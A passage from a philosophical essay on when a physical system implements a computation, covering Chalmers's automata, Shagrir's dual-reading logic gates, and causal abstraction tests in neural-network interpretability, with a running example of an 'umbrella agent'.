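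To pass this test, each part must respond to what was in every other part. Chalmers describes a system that does this by brute force. If its three parts contain a, b and c, and the next input is I, then at the next step every part holds the string abcI. If somebody had changed b beforehand, all three parts would now contain the changed version. Each part therefore holds a complete record of the system's history, which we can map to whatever value the CSA requires. Although it only copies, the system satisfies the strong conditionals and keeps its parts in separate regions.

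The drawback is that each part triples in length at every step, even if we ignore the added inputs. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long, and Chalmers remarks that the system would soon be larger than the known universe. With n components the factor is n per step, so an imitation of a brain would run out of room within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers argues that any construction of Putnam's kind must grow like this, because a part that responds to everything without doing the right calculation has to store everything.

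The growth argument is enough to exclude rocks, walls and scratched switches, but it does so for a practical reason. Chalmers admits that the copying system shouldn't count as an implementation even if there were room for it, and concludes that his definition needs a further condition on causal structure. One suggestion is to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, instead of the long list of unrelated cases that the copying system relies on. Another is to require causal relevance. He doesn't work out either suggestion and leaves the task as a challenge.

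Shiller reviews several candidates for the missing condition. One is naturalness, which excludes parts or states whose only definitions are complicated and arbitrary. It would rule out his Mirror Grid, which resembles the copying system. In the Mirror Grid, two facing mirrors reflect each other, and every cell gradually fills with images of the whole grid's past. Shiller accepts Chalmers's point that no sharp line separates natural states from unnatural ones, but he thinks a functionalist may have to accept that consciousness has vague boundaries too. He is more cautious about conditions on where the parts are, because nobody yet knows how best to divide a brain into functional parts, and the best division might have overlapping parts.

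Campbell and Yang point out that the counterfactual account makes every deterministic system compute some function. If something moved the planets to new positions, they would still follow the laws of motion, so on this account the solar system computes those laws. Campbell and Yang accept this, and so does Chalmers. The theory of mind requires different systems to compute different things, which is compatible with planets computing something.

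### Do unused transitions matter?

Other critics think that requiring strong conditionals is too strict. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, accepts that a rock reproduces only a trace of a program, but argues that a trace is enough. He is arguing against the view that running the right program produces conscious experience.

Bishop imagines a robot, R1, that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Suppose that R1's program gives it an experience of red. We then delete, one by one, the branches of the program that the robot doesn't take while it looks at this square. The result is a second robot, R2, which runs through one fixed sequence of states. The deletions never change what the robot actually does. So if R1 has the experience and R2 doesn't, then at some point removing an unused piece of program changed the experience. Bishop finds that implausible. He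 concludes that R2 has the experience too, and that any open physical system would have it as well, since even a rock can reproduce R2's sequence.

Chalmers objected, in discussion with Bishop, that R2 is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by describing a damaged R1 whose camera has come loose and whose image memory is stuck on a red square. This robot will also report red whatever is in front of it, but its program is intact and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same.

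Chalmers's remarks about people without working senses weaken this answer, because they suggest that we should move the boundary inward and treat the stored picture as the input. If that picture changed, the damaged R1 would report a different colour, but R2 would not. So the damaged R1 still satisfies the strong conditionals. This doesn't refute Bishop's main argument, which relies on the intuition that unused machinery can't affect experience.

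*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) had already used a related case against computational theories of consciousness. It describes a machine called Olympia, which reproduces one run of a program using a row of troughs. Olympia by itself can't respond to anything else. Maudlin then attaches a device that stays idle unless some trough isn't in its expected starting state, in which case it makes the computation come out right. The machine now supports all the counterfactuals, but its physical activity on the original run is the same as before. If only the second machine is conscious on that run, its consciousness depends on a device that is idle throughout.

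*Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Chalmers discusses a simpler version, in which somebody blocks a connection that is idle at the time. Maudlin holds that this could not change or end an experience. Chalmers doesn't say whether he agrees. He answers that the counterfactuals such a connection supports help determine which computation a system performs, and that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, likewise presents counterfactual structure as the natural reply to the rock example, and then separately asks what follows for consciousness.

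The intuition is much less persuasive for beliefs. If, on a clear morning, we deleted everything in the umbrella agent's comparator that it didn't need for that morning's choice, register A would still hold 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent would still leave the umbrella at home. But it would also leave the umbrella at home if A held 0.99 for rain. It is hard to see why we should call that number the agent's confidence in rain, since no value of it would change what the agent did. Perhaps an experience depends only on what is happening at the time, but a belief is at least partly a matter of what someone would do in other circumstances, so the requirement of counterfactual support looks right for beliefs.

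### Sprevak's criticisms

Sprevak agrees with Chalmers that components should correspond to independent physical parts, and considers this the most important element of the account. But he objects to defining independence in terms of distinct regions.

Some genuine computers don't satisfy the condition. A device can store different components in the same place as vibrations of different frequencies, much as AM radio carries different stations. Early computers stored data as pulses that travelled one after another through the same tube of mercury. Modern ones move data around in memory and keep track of it with pointers. Chalmers discusses the last case and proposes that the computer implements a more complicated CSA that includes the pointers. This CSA then stands in a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. Something similar might work for the mercury memory, but he allows that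 a looser independence condition could turn out to be better.

Sprevak also argues that the condition lets in too many systems. He takes as many neighbouring regions of a rock as the CSA has components. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any automaton we like. If we treat whatever happens at the borders between regions as the inputs and outputs that pass between them, the rock as a whole goes through the right sequence of lists. This construction matches only the actual run. Sprevak writes that giving the transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", but he doesn't show how. The ten strips suggest it is harder than he thinks, since each region would have to react correctly to every combination of states in the others. If Chalmers's growth argument is right, no region of a rock could do that for long. Sprevak is more convincing when he says nobody has yet defined independence in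 a way that admits the mercury and excludes the copying system.

He prefers to define it through what the parts represent. If we must know what a brain's parts represent before we can say which computation the brain carries out, we can't use the computation to discover what those parts represent.

Sprevak also objects that Chalmers does not explain the mapping between physical and abstract states. If the mapping depended on somebody's judgement, implementation would too. The mapping might also commit us to the existence of mathematical objects. Sprevak concedes that this is a general problem, because measurement relies on mappings as well. It gives no special reason to doubt that a brain implements one CSA rather than another.

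The criticism most relevant to beliefs and desires is that a CSA leaves out important distinctions in how a machine works. Chalmers holds that we can translate any other kind of computing machine into a CSA. Sprevak grants that the translation preserves what the machine computes, but denies that it preserves how the machine computes it. A Turing machine, for instance, has a tape that holds data and a head that controls what happens to the data. In the CSA, both become entries in one long list, and the definition doesn't require a physical system to realise them differently. Brown similarly objects that CSAs don't represent algorithms clearly. We could label some entries "data" and others "control", as Sprevak suggests, but other machines have different distinctions, and we would have to add new labels for each.

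For the umbrella agent, the CSA is a list of ten numbers with a rule for each. Under these rules, clouds change the first two numbers, the next four stay fixed, and the last two depend on both groups. This is far more detail than a finite-state automaton or a record of behaviour would provide, and it is enough to distinguish the agent from the switch. But nothing in the list identifies the first two numbers as beliefs or the next four as desires. The agent may also have more than one such list, since Shagrir argues that one system could implement several complex automata at once.

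## One causal structure, several computations

Shagrir's argument that one system can implement several automata starts with logic gates, the small circuits that make up digital computers. A two-input gate takes a 0 or a 1 on each input and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. But a physical gate works with voltages, so we can't say which kind it is until we decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1.

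### One gate, two readings

Shagrir describes a gate, P, that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. It emits between 5 and 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in every other case. If we count voltages above 5 as 1 and lower ones as 0, P outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If we instead set the threshold at 2.5 volts, P outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate.

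Four P gates in a row compute four ANDs on one reading and four ORs on the other. Shagrir agrees that we can't get a mixture by setting the threshold at 5 volts for some gates and 2.5 for others, because we have to interpret voltages the same way at every gate. He gets a mixture by adding another gate, S, which emits between 5 and 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if at least one input is below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. S is an AND gate on both readings. The chain S-P-S-P therefore computes AND-AND-AND-AND with the threshold at 5 volts and AND-OR-AND-OR with the threshold at 2.5.

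In the run below, each gate after the first receives the previous gate's output and one new input.

| Gate | Inputs | Output | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7 V, 3 V | 3 V | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 3 V, 1 V | 3 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| S | 3 V, 7 V | 3 V | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 3 V, 1 V | 3 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

Both readings pass Chalmers's tests for implementing a CSA. Each gate occupies its own region and responds to the voltages on both of its inputs. The strong conditionals hold for every combination of voltages, and the chain doesn't need to store a record of its past. Each value also covers a single unbroken range of voltage, so the readings don't group unrelated physical conditions together as Putnam's states do.

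Chalmers had already accepted that a system that implements a complex automaton usually implements simpler ones as well. Shagrir argues for the stronger claim that engineers could use such gates to build a machine that implements two complex automata with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory.

He offers the gates as an illustration and says that he has no mathematical proof. His method has limits, because a further gate he describes, Q, is impossible. Q is supposed to be an exclusive-or (XOR) gate with the line at 5 volts and a NAND gate with the line at 2.5. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 7 volts. With the line at 5 volts, they count as 0 and 1, so Q must emit more than 5 volts to be an XOR gate. With the line at 2.5, they both count as 1, so Q must emit less than 2.5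 volts to be a NAND gate.

The same difficulty prevents a gate from being an XOR gate on both readings. Two lines divide the voltage on a wire into three ranges, but the output of such a gate would need four, one for each combination of values on the two readings. The umbrella agent adds numbers, and the last digit of a binary sum is the XOR of the last digits of the numbers added, so redrawing the line wouldn't turn the agent's additions into a different set of additions. But a gate that is XOR on one reading can still be OR on the other, so even a machine that does arithmetic might also perform a second computation.

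### Restricting how we group states

The cognitive scientist Matthias Scheutz thinks the main weakness of Chalmers's account is how much freedom it gives us in grouping physical states. He had earlier criticised Copeland's conditions on similar grounds, arguing in *Do Walls Compute After All?* that a construction like Putnam's could satisfy them, so philosophers still lacked an adequate notion of implementation. Shagrir cites another case from the physicist Christopher Moore, who showed in 1990 how to embed a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, in the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors. The particle's coordinates encode the machine's entire tape.

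Scheutz's own theory, which Shagrir summarises, takes the grouping from an established physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits. A single "characteristic" automaton then describes the system's entire causal structure relative to that grouping. The system implements another automaton only if every system with the same characteristic automaton also implements it. A rock may have a complicated characteristic automaton in quantum mechanics but presumably has a very simple one in a theory of large objects.

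P's characteristic automaton is a gate with three values, low, middle and high. Any device that implements this gate also implements an AND gate on one reading and an OR gate on the other, so both readings pass Scheutz's test. We could insist that only the characteristic automaton matters for having a mind. Shagrir considers this ad hoc, because a woman would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

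He also doubts that functionalists are entitled to Scheutz's choice of physical theory. A computer scientist can choose a grouping because it makes a device easy to build or use. But functionalists want to explain minds in terms of computation, so their argument would be circular if they chose a grouping because it implied that people have minds and rocks don't.

Godfrey-Smith proposes that the parts of a system should be independent and that the physical states we group together should be similar. Shagrir accepts both conditions but points out that his gates meet them, since 3 volts is similar to both 1 volt and 7 volts.

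Godfrey-Smith's similarity condition can't decide between AND and OR for gate P, but it does reduce the number of rival computations. To carry two unrelated computations on the same wires, a machine would need four ranges of voltage, and at least one reading would have to group ranges that aren't next to each other. It might, for example, count the lowest and highest voltages as 0 and everything between them as 1. The similarity condition gives us a reason to reject such a reading.

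### Inputs, outputs and the wider mechanism

Suppose P takes inputs from a cloud sensor and a barometer and controls a mechanical arm that picks up an umbrella. If the arm moves only when it receives more than 5 volts, it seems natural to call P an AND gate. If the arm moves whenever it receives more than 2.5 volts, "OR gate" seems the better description.

Shagrir agrees that a connection like this can settle a particular case, but he denies that it solves the general problem. If an arm makes a small movement between 2.5 and 5 volts and a large one above 5, we have to decide whether the small movement counts as moving, which is the same problem we had with the voltages.

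If we answered by specifying the inputs and outputs physically, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf raise a similar objection to the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, who identifies computations by physical properties such as specific voltages. On his proposal, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions. So do two electrical AND gates if one works between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100.

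Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher known for a mechanistic account of computation, looks instead at the task a computation performs within a larger mechanism. To identify a system's inputs and outputs, we have to know which external events cause which internal ones. For a brain, it might be enough to look as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

Shagrir thinks this proposal can mean two things. It may mean that the system implements both automata, and its surroundings determine which one matters for its mental life. In that case, implementing an automaton isn't enough for having a mind. Or it may mean that the surroundings are part of the automaton, and then we can regroup external events just as we regrouped voltages.

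Piccinini could accept the first option, because he isn't trying to show that computation is sufficient for a mind. It also seems sensible for beliefs, since whether some state of the umbrella agent is about rain may well depend on its connection with clouds. But then this connection would help determine what the agent believes, which we hoped the agent's internal computation would do alone.

Shagrir and the philosopher Frances Egan disagree about what kind of external facts matter to what a system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the same physical gate to an arm with two pressure sensors. In one, pressure produces high voltages and the arm moves if either sensor detects it, so we explain the movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other, pressure produces low voltages and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it,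 so we explain the movement better by saying that the gate computes AND. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines what the gate computes.

Egan answers in The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts are enough. She thinks the gate's computational description is determinate once we specify how the gate behaves under each set of voltages. Her answer is convincing for the arm, whose two arrangements differ in their wiring, but less helpful for P, where the wiring and the gate's behavior at every voltage are the same on both readings.

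### Requiring equal information

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise a newer account from their 2024 book. Its central condition, which they call physical-computational equivalence, is that a running system's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states we map them to. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that we must be able to infer the course of the computation from each physical state.

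Both two-valued readings of P seem to fail this condition. With the line at 5 volts, an output of 0 is compatible with three pairs of inputs: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But if we measure an output of 1 volt, we know that both inputs were below 2.5 volts and hence were both 0, so the voltage gives us more information about the computation than the 0 does. Likewise, on the OR reading, we can infer from an output of 7 volts that both inputs were 1, but we can't infer this from an output of 1 alone. The three-valued description of P meets the condition because its values record the same distinctions that the gate makes.

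Unlike the other repairs, this condition gives us a reason to reject both AND and OR. In *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini write that claims of indeterminacy in general rely on mappings that violate the condition.

But it could be too strict. Shagrir's complaint about neurons with an unexpected third level applies here too, because discovering such a level might show that a brain never implemented the computation we attributed to it. Whether a system passes may also depend on how finely we describe its physical states. In a real circuit, the exact output voltage often varies slightly with the inputs that produced it, and if we counted those variations, many ordinary gates would fail.

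In The Brains Blog's *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, Anderson and Piccinini also expressly deny that physical systems have unique computational descriptions. They allow a system to implement one computation embedded in another, provided that each meets the condition.

### Exchanging 0 and 1

We can also change a gate's description without changing which voltages count as high or low. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate that emits a high voltage (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both of its inputs are high, and a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The gate computes AND if high means true, and OR if low means true.

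A few functions stay the same when we exchange 0 and 1. One is negation, which turns each value into the other. Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Of the about 4.3 billion functions from five binary inputs to one binary output, only 65,536 stay the same.

The problem also affects systems whose values vary continuously. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. The box adds if we take the voltages to stand for numbers, but multiplies if we take them to stand for the logarithms of numbers, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product.

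Fresco and colleagues' real example is a neuron in the locust that responds to approaching objects and usually triggers an escape. It, too, may add or multiply, depending on how we interpret its signals. Investigators can't determine which from the relation between its inputs and output alone, so they have to examine neighbouring structures as well. Fresco and colleagues suggest that a brain with limited resources might use one structure for several tasks, with a different computation for each. They don't regard the ambiguity as a defect in brains or in neuroscience.

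Exchanging 0 and 1 only renames the groups of physical states. Shagrir counts Anderson and Piccinini among the philosophers who deny that this interpretation is part of a computational theory. For them, the gate has one computational structure that we can describe in two ways.

Moving the line is different because it changes which physical differences affect the value. For example, 1 volt and 3 volts have the same value when the line is at 5 volts but different values when it is at 2.5 volts. Fresco and colleagues can describe both cases within their framework but leave open whether the two are the same kind of indeterminacy.

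Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, use the term for cases where there is no fact of the matter about which of several functions a system computes. Chalmers would instead count both readings of P as objectively true.

### Two minds in one brain

Chalmers applies the same view to minds, granting that one piece of matter could have more than one mind. His example is a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs at once. This amounts to assigning a mind to a physical system together with one of the automata it implements, rather than to the system alone.

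The two programs in his example could use different parts of the computer, or take turns. Shagrir's two automata use the same parts at the same time, which he thinks makes the result much harder to accept. He asks us to suppose that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, a claim Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis. A brain built from gates like P and S might then have a second mind as complex as the first.

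He also describes a brain that would implement the same automaton twice. Two inputs of 3 volts to gate S count as 0 and 0 on one reading and as 1 and 1 on the other, so a machine built from such gates could be in two different states of the same automaton at once. If experiences depend on these states, one mind might see a ball as entirely red while the other saw it as entirely blue. The limit on XOR gates is a particular problem for this version, because a machine that stored each digit as a single voltage couldn't do any binary arithmetic that was the same on both readings.

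Shagrir argues in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012) that these possibilities weaken the sufficiency thesis in three ways. They raise epistemological problems, because the additional mind would be deluded and would have no effect on behaviour. If a body's muscles responded only to voltages above 5, for example, a mind that belonged to the 2.5-volt reading might decide to raise an arm, and the arm would not move. Shagrir also thinks that two minds in one physical system would undermine the idea that mental facts depend on physical ones. Finally, he doubts that the thesis could serve as a foundation for a computational science of the mind, which is one of Chalmers's aims for it.

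None of this refutes Chalmers, who can accept the extra minds. Shagrir acknowledges that nobody knows what an automaton must be like to produce a mind, so nobody can show that the second automaton would produce one. Still, his gates show that even a strict definition of implementation can let one brain implement two computations of similar complexity.

In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022), Hemmo and Shenker reach a similar conclusion from statistical mechanics, which relates the exact states of physical systems to their large-scale properties. An exact state has many partial descriptions, such as a gas's volume or its distribution of energy, and each groups exact states differently. A computation needs a physical process and an assignment of values to such groups. Since no grouping is physically privileged, Hemmo and Shenker conclude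 that a brain implements more than one computation during the same period.

Their argument assumes the simple mapping account, which Chalmers rejects. But they also defend a modest version of the theorem, on which some fairly simple systems implement several computations at once even under stricter definitions. They consider this version uncontroversial and cite examples, including Shagrir's.

Hemmo and Shenker then argue that interaction with the environment does not single out one computation. A measuring device responds to only some of a system's properties, but the grouping it selects may depend on which of its own properties interacts with the system. One may interact electromagnetically and another gravitationally, and these interactions may select different groupings. To decide which interaction counts, we would need another device, and the same problem would arise for that one.

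They respond by identifying mental states with physical ones. If a certain physical property of a brain is a certain experience, that property is special whatever its surroundings, and the regress stops. But a computation would no longer explain why the brain has a mind, and a creature made of different materials couldn't share our mental states merely by computing as we do. The identity theory also has a practical problem, because it implies that some physical property is the belief that it will rain but doesn't show us how to recognise which one.

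### Choosing a computation for a purpose

Curtis-Trudel argues that we don't need a single correct grouping. The nineteenth-century logician Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting. We can correctly count the same pile as one pack or as 52 cards. On Curtis-Trudel's view, a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a scheme, which groups physical states and then assigns values to the groups. We can change the grouping, as with Shagrir's gate P, or only the values, as when we exchange 0 and 1.

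Once we choose a scheme, experiments can show whether a system implements a given computation. Engineers have good reasons to choose a particular scheme because they design circuits to keep certain voltages apart. For brains, researchers need a scheme that fits both behaviour and what they know about neural structure. Where several schemes fit equally well, Curtis-Trudel allows a choice based on convenience or familiarity.

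This works well when the question is how to predict or explain what a brain does. It works less well when we want to know what a person wants, because different answers may be convenient for different researchers, and an answer's convenience to a researcher doesn't show what the person would choose. A defender of relative computation could reply that some further fact about people determines which scheme matters for desires. That may be correct, but it relies on something beyond causal structure.

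Even if such a fact selected a single scheme, the labelling question would remain. Rival readings of P differ on whether 3 volts counts as 0 or 1, but two accounts of the umbrella agent can match on every value and rule and still differ on whether register B holds its desires.

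## Testing implementation by intervention

Chalmers requires a system's causal structure to mirror the computation's, but he does not make fully clear which mappings between the two are acceptable. Researchers who study causation have since developed a more precise account of mirroring, called causal abstraction. They apply it mainly to artificial neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units that add up weighted inputs from the layer before. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as a general theory of implementation. They point out that researchers can record and alter every unit of an artificial network, which nobody can yet do with a brain. Networks therefore give us some idea of what complete causal knowledge would settle.

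An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside so that we can observe the effects. For example, an engineer intervenes on the umbrella agent by writing 0.9 into the rain entry of register A, regardless of the weather. The theory describes both the physical system and the computation as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for each variable, much like Chalmers's CSAs.

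Call the model of the physical system L, for low-level, and the model of the computation H, for high-level. A map τ turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here Run(L, i) means the values of all L's variables under intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the physical system and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then apply it to the computation. If the two results always match, H correctly predicts what would happen to the system under every intervention that we can express in H's terms.

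### Grouping variables and recarving them

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Three XNOR gates can do this, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same. Gate B₁ compares inputs A₁ and A₂, gate B₂ compares A₃ and A₄, and gate C compares B₁ with B₂.

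They then build a small neural network that does the same job. Every unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The four units in the first layer have the weighted sums x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the first two units both output 0 when x₁ and x₂ match, and otherwise one of them outputs 1. The last two units do the same for x₃ and x₄.

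Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. The remaining layers calculate |p − q| − 0.99(p + q). The result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 when exactly one pair matches, 0 when both match, and −1.98 when neither matches. The output unit turns −1.98 into 0.

To find the circuit in the network, we assign B₁ to the first two units and B₂ to the last two. We count each variable as 1 when its two units are equal, and C as 1 when the output is 0. We ignore the second layer. The table shows one run with and without an intervention.

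| Inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 | First layer | Network's output | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| B₁ set to 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In the second row, we forced the first two units to 0, and the network did what the circuit does when we force B₁ to 1. Geiger and colleagues call the circuit a constructive abstraction of the network, because we obtain it by sorting the network's variables into separate groups and reading one circuit variable from each group. This preserves component-wise decoding, in which we read the value of each part of a computation from one physical part alone. Chalmers's distinct-region condition has much the same purpose.

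Researchers built this network by hand, but training usually spreads information over many units, each of which helps carry several variables. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a network that had learned the matching task. No grouping of its units revealed the circuit, but the experimenters found it after rotating the space of activations, which replaced the units' values with weighted combinations of them.

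Such a change of variables, called a translation, redescribes a system in new variables through a one-to-one function, so no information is lost. In the umbrella agent, we could replace the comparator's totals, 4.6 for taking the umbrella and 5.6 for leaving it, with their sum, 10.2, and their difference, −1. If we set the difference to +1 and keep the sum fixed, the totals become 5.6 and 4.6, and the agent takes the umbrella. Intervening on one new variable thus changes two old ones in a coordinated way.

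On Geiger and colleagues' definition, a system implements a computation if we can translate the system and then find the computation by grouping. This allows even a differently wired circuit to implement the three-gate computation. In one such circuit, D₁ compares A₁ with A₂, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies D₂. No component takes D₁ as input, and none compares the second pair. But we can recover the three-gate circuit exactly by letting B₁ be D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. This mapping is invertible, so each circuit is a translation of the other.

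To set B₁ to 1 without disturbing B₂, however, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it ignores the first pair and reports whether the second pair matches. To set B₁ to 0, we fix D₁ at 0 and make D₂ report whether the second pair differs. These interventions look more like building a different machine than setting a part of this one. But they give the right result every time, and we can perform them in any combination without one interfering with another.

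### Finding any algorithm in any network

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit every translation, any neural network implements any algorithm for a task that the network performs. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
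- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activation that would lead to each possible output.
- We can match the algorithm's variables to separate units in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof constructs the translation one layer at a time. No layer loses information, so the activations in each layer identify the input. A complicated enough translation can use them to compute the value the algorithm's variable would have at that point, and can represent that value as a separate variable. It stores the earlier values in a spare variable. When we intervene, the reverse translation produces activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore performs the algorithm's computation,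 while the network carries the information and delivers the output.

Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Putnam's rock matches only a single run. Chalmers's repaired version, with a dial and a record of inputs, satisfies the strong conditionals but has only one undivided state. In the new construction, each variable of the algorithm has its own counterpart, and we can set several counterparts at once to values from different inputs and still get the output the algorithm would give. The ten scratched strips failed this kind of test. Chalmers's copying system passed it, but only by tripling in size at every step. A network's layers needn't grow, because the theorem treats activations as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Real hardware has limited precision, so Chalmers's growth argument may still partly apply in practice.

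The theorem covers only interventions with values that some other input, or some other intervention of this kind, would produce. Like Putnam's second result, it applies only to systems that already behave correctly. Rival decompositions agree about behaviour, so the theorem can still apply to all of them. If a network trained to make the umbrella agent's choices meets the five assumptions, it implements an algorithm for each rival under some translation, and every intervention the theorem covers will confirm each algorithm.

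### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained translations of varying complexity. To test each one, they ran a network on one input, replaced a translated variable with the value it has for another input, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's prediction. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

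They began with small networks that had learned the matching task almost perfectly. Under linear translations, which use only weighted sums, accuracy for two algorithms that compare the pairs fell substantially by the third layer, which seemed to show where the comparisons took place. Under non-linear translations, accuracy was near its maximum in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The most complex translations exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights. A third algorithm, which first copies one of the inputs, stayed at about 50 per cent under every translation they tried. They suspect that their translations weren't powerful enough to find it.

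The other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million adjustable weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should be followed by "Juana". Only models with at least 160 million weights learned the task. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues found this algorithm in models of every size, and with perfect accuracy in untrained ones. Untrained models don't perform the task, so these results go beyond the theorem.

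Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. It began to master the task at around step 3,000, but with an eight-layer non-linear translation they found the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The accuracy of linear translations, however, rose roughly in line with the model's performance. They share the intuition that linear translations reveal what the model really does, but say they can't justify it formally.

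### Permitting only simple translations

The theorem doesn't hold if we permit only linear translations, and much research on neural networks already makes this restriction. One reason is that a later part of the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. This reason is partly causal, because it appeals to how networks work. But networks also combine their weighted sums in non-linear ways, and Geiger and colleagues cite small trained networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. If a network does this, permitting only linear translations would hide part of its causal structure.

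Linear translations can also be too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with normal grammar and one extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this unit, but a linear translation can still make it seem that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

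A simplified version with two numbers shows how. Let g be the extra unit's value, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let s be the quantity that actually controls the verb, −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". For a sentence about a man, g and s are both −1. We can also describe this state using g and s − g, which is 0. If we set g to +1 and hold s − g at 0, s must also become +1, and the model writes "are". Changing g changes the verb only because we chose to hold s − g fixed.

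Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear translation can create a parasite feature from any two directions in a network's activations if the first separates the inputs clearly enough and the second steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. Other researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues seemed to find this variable, since switching it off for 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the translation used, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. This is strong but not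 conclusive evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions to carry, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

This suggests a limit that does come from causation. We could require every variable to affect the output when the system runs without intervention. That would exclude the extra gender unit and D₁ in the rewired circuit. It may not exclude the translations in the 2025 theorem, which draw on activations that the network does use.

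Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a more general reason for keeping maps simple, which is that a complicated map may hide the computation we attribute to the system. They suggest limiting the work a map can do, for example to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This describes well what goes wrong in the theorem. But they defend the limit on practical grounds, since anyone using a system as a computer has to load the input and read out the answer in a reasonable time. They would also relax the limit when the computation itself takes more than polynomial time.

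Nobody uses a translation to set a brain's state, so it is less clear why a limit on the translation's complexity should determine what the brain computes. A translation's complexity may be objective, but the cutoff we choose is an added preference. Geiger and colleagues similarly conclude that any restriction on translations has to rest on more than interventions, because even an unnatural translation gives us perfect control of the system.

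### Judging translations by what they predict

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and ask separately which implementations explain anything. Suppose a child succeeds at the matching task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the three-gate method, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was probably using something narrower. An algorithm is a good explanation when it helps us predict such new cases, which is more likely when its variables are native to how the system works.

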